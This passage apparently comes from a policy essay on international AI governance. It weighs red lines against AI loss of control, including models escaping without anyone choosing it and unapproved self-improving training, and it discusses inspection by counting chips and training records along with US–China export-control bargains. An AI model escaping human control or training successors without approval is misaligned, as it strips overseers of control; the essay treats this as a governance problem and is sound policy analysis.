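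Red lines are less suited to loss of control than to nuclear weapons, because a president decides whether to delegate a launch, while a model might escape without anyone choosing to let it. The line would therefore have to be at an earlier step that people do choose, such as training a model to improve its successor without human approval at each stage. Agreeing to that would mean giving up much more, because companies hope to gain speed from this kind of automation, and Japanese and Russian planners welcome milder forms of it.

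Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons than to proposals about loss of control. India and Russia may respond similarly, since their documents discuss attackers more concretely than machines that escape human control. Governments could therefore agree on a red line on misuse first, but it wouldn't cover a model that does harm without a human attacker.

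#### Limits with inspection

None of the six governments has proposed a ceiling on AI capabilities that foreign inspectors would verify. Their insistence on sovereignty makes such a ceiling harder to agree on but does not rule it out. All six belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants on their territory. Because they consented by treaty and the same rules apply to every member, they can accept inspection without giving up the principle of sovereignty.

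However, chemical plants are easier to inspect than AI models, because a visitor can take a sample without acquiring the factory, while anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model. Inspectors could instead count chips and examine records of large training runs, which need big data centres that are hard to hide. These checks would work less well as developers learned to train capable models with less computing power, and they would miss improvements made after training.

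The Gulf states already accept something close to this in the American conditions on their chip purchases. Those conditions show that a government will let outsiders monitor its computing power if it gets something valuable in return, though they don't limit what a model may do.

In Shanghai, the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists in return for cooperation. He proposes removing a few less sensitive companies as a trial, along with a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests that both countries recognise. Sceptics reply that China would gain real capability in exchange for goodwill. The trade would fall far short of inspection, but Washington could relist the companies if China stopped cooperating.
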